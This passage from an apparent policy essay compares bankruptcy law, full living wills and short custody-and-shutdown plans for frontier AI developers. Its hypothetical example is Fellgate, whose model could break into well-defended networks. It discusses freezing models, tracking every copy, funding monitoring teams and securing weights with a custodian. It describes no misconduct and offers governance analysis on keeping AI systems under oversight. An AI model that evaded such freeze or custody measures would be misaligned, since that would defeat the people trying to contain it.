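Some groups had instead set up a service company that employed the staff, held the contracts and had its own money, so it could keep operating if the rest of the group failed. An AI group could put its monitoring team and filters in such a company, and a buyer of the model could then hire the whole team through one contract. The FCA warned that service companies carry their own risks. The arrangement would also not suit a group whose safety staff work closely with the engineers who train the models. For most large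 groups, a list of shared systems and people would probably be enough.

The parent's wealth can also hide a division's problems. An independent developer that dismissed half its safety team to save money would probably show other signs of trouble, but a division could do the same while its parent reported record profits. The staffing trigger should therefore apply to the division itself.

### Three designs compared

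A wind-down plan could make a large difference for Fellgate, the hypothetical developer with 60 hospitals among its customers. Under bankruptcy law alone, its trustee would begin with an inaccurate list of copies and no agreed home for Fellgate 7, the model that could break into well-defended networks. The trustee might correct the list and find a home for the model in time, but that depends too much on luck. Requiring nothing beyond bankruptcy law costs healthy developers nothing, and it may be good enough for a company like Character.AI, whose models were no more dangerous than free ones.

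A full living will, like those of the largest US banks, would cover every part of the company and include a strategy for selling each business. It would help a trustee most if Fellgate had dozens of subsidiaries in different countries. But a frontier developer changes faster than a bank, so a 2,000-page document from last year might describe a model Fellgate had since retired and data centres it no longer rented. Writing it would also occupy people who could be checking the inventory.

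Under a short custody-and-shutdown plan, Fellgate would keep a current inventory, name the people who could freeze its models, sign an agreement with a custodian for Fellgate 7 and rehearse once a year. The plan would leave out the sale strategy. Fellgate would also need the service map, the bonus agreements and the reserve, because hospitals depend on Fellgate 6. When the company's cash or staffing reached the first trigger, it would write a detailed execution plan, as British banks do.

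The short plan is the best of these designs for most frontier developers. It would let Fellgate's trustee freeze the models within an hour, pay the monitoring team and send Fellgate 7 to its vault in the first week. The plan would not settle whether the trustee could accept $300 million less for Fellgate 6 from a safer buyer, since only a change in bankruptcy law could do that. It also would not guarantee that staff had found every copy.

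A state could adopt this duty before Congress does. According to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three federal bills would override stronger state laws, and California already requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The state could require the framework to include a custody-and-shutdown plan, extend the duty to anyone who buys the weights, and use the first round of rehearsals to find out which parts of the plan work.
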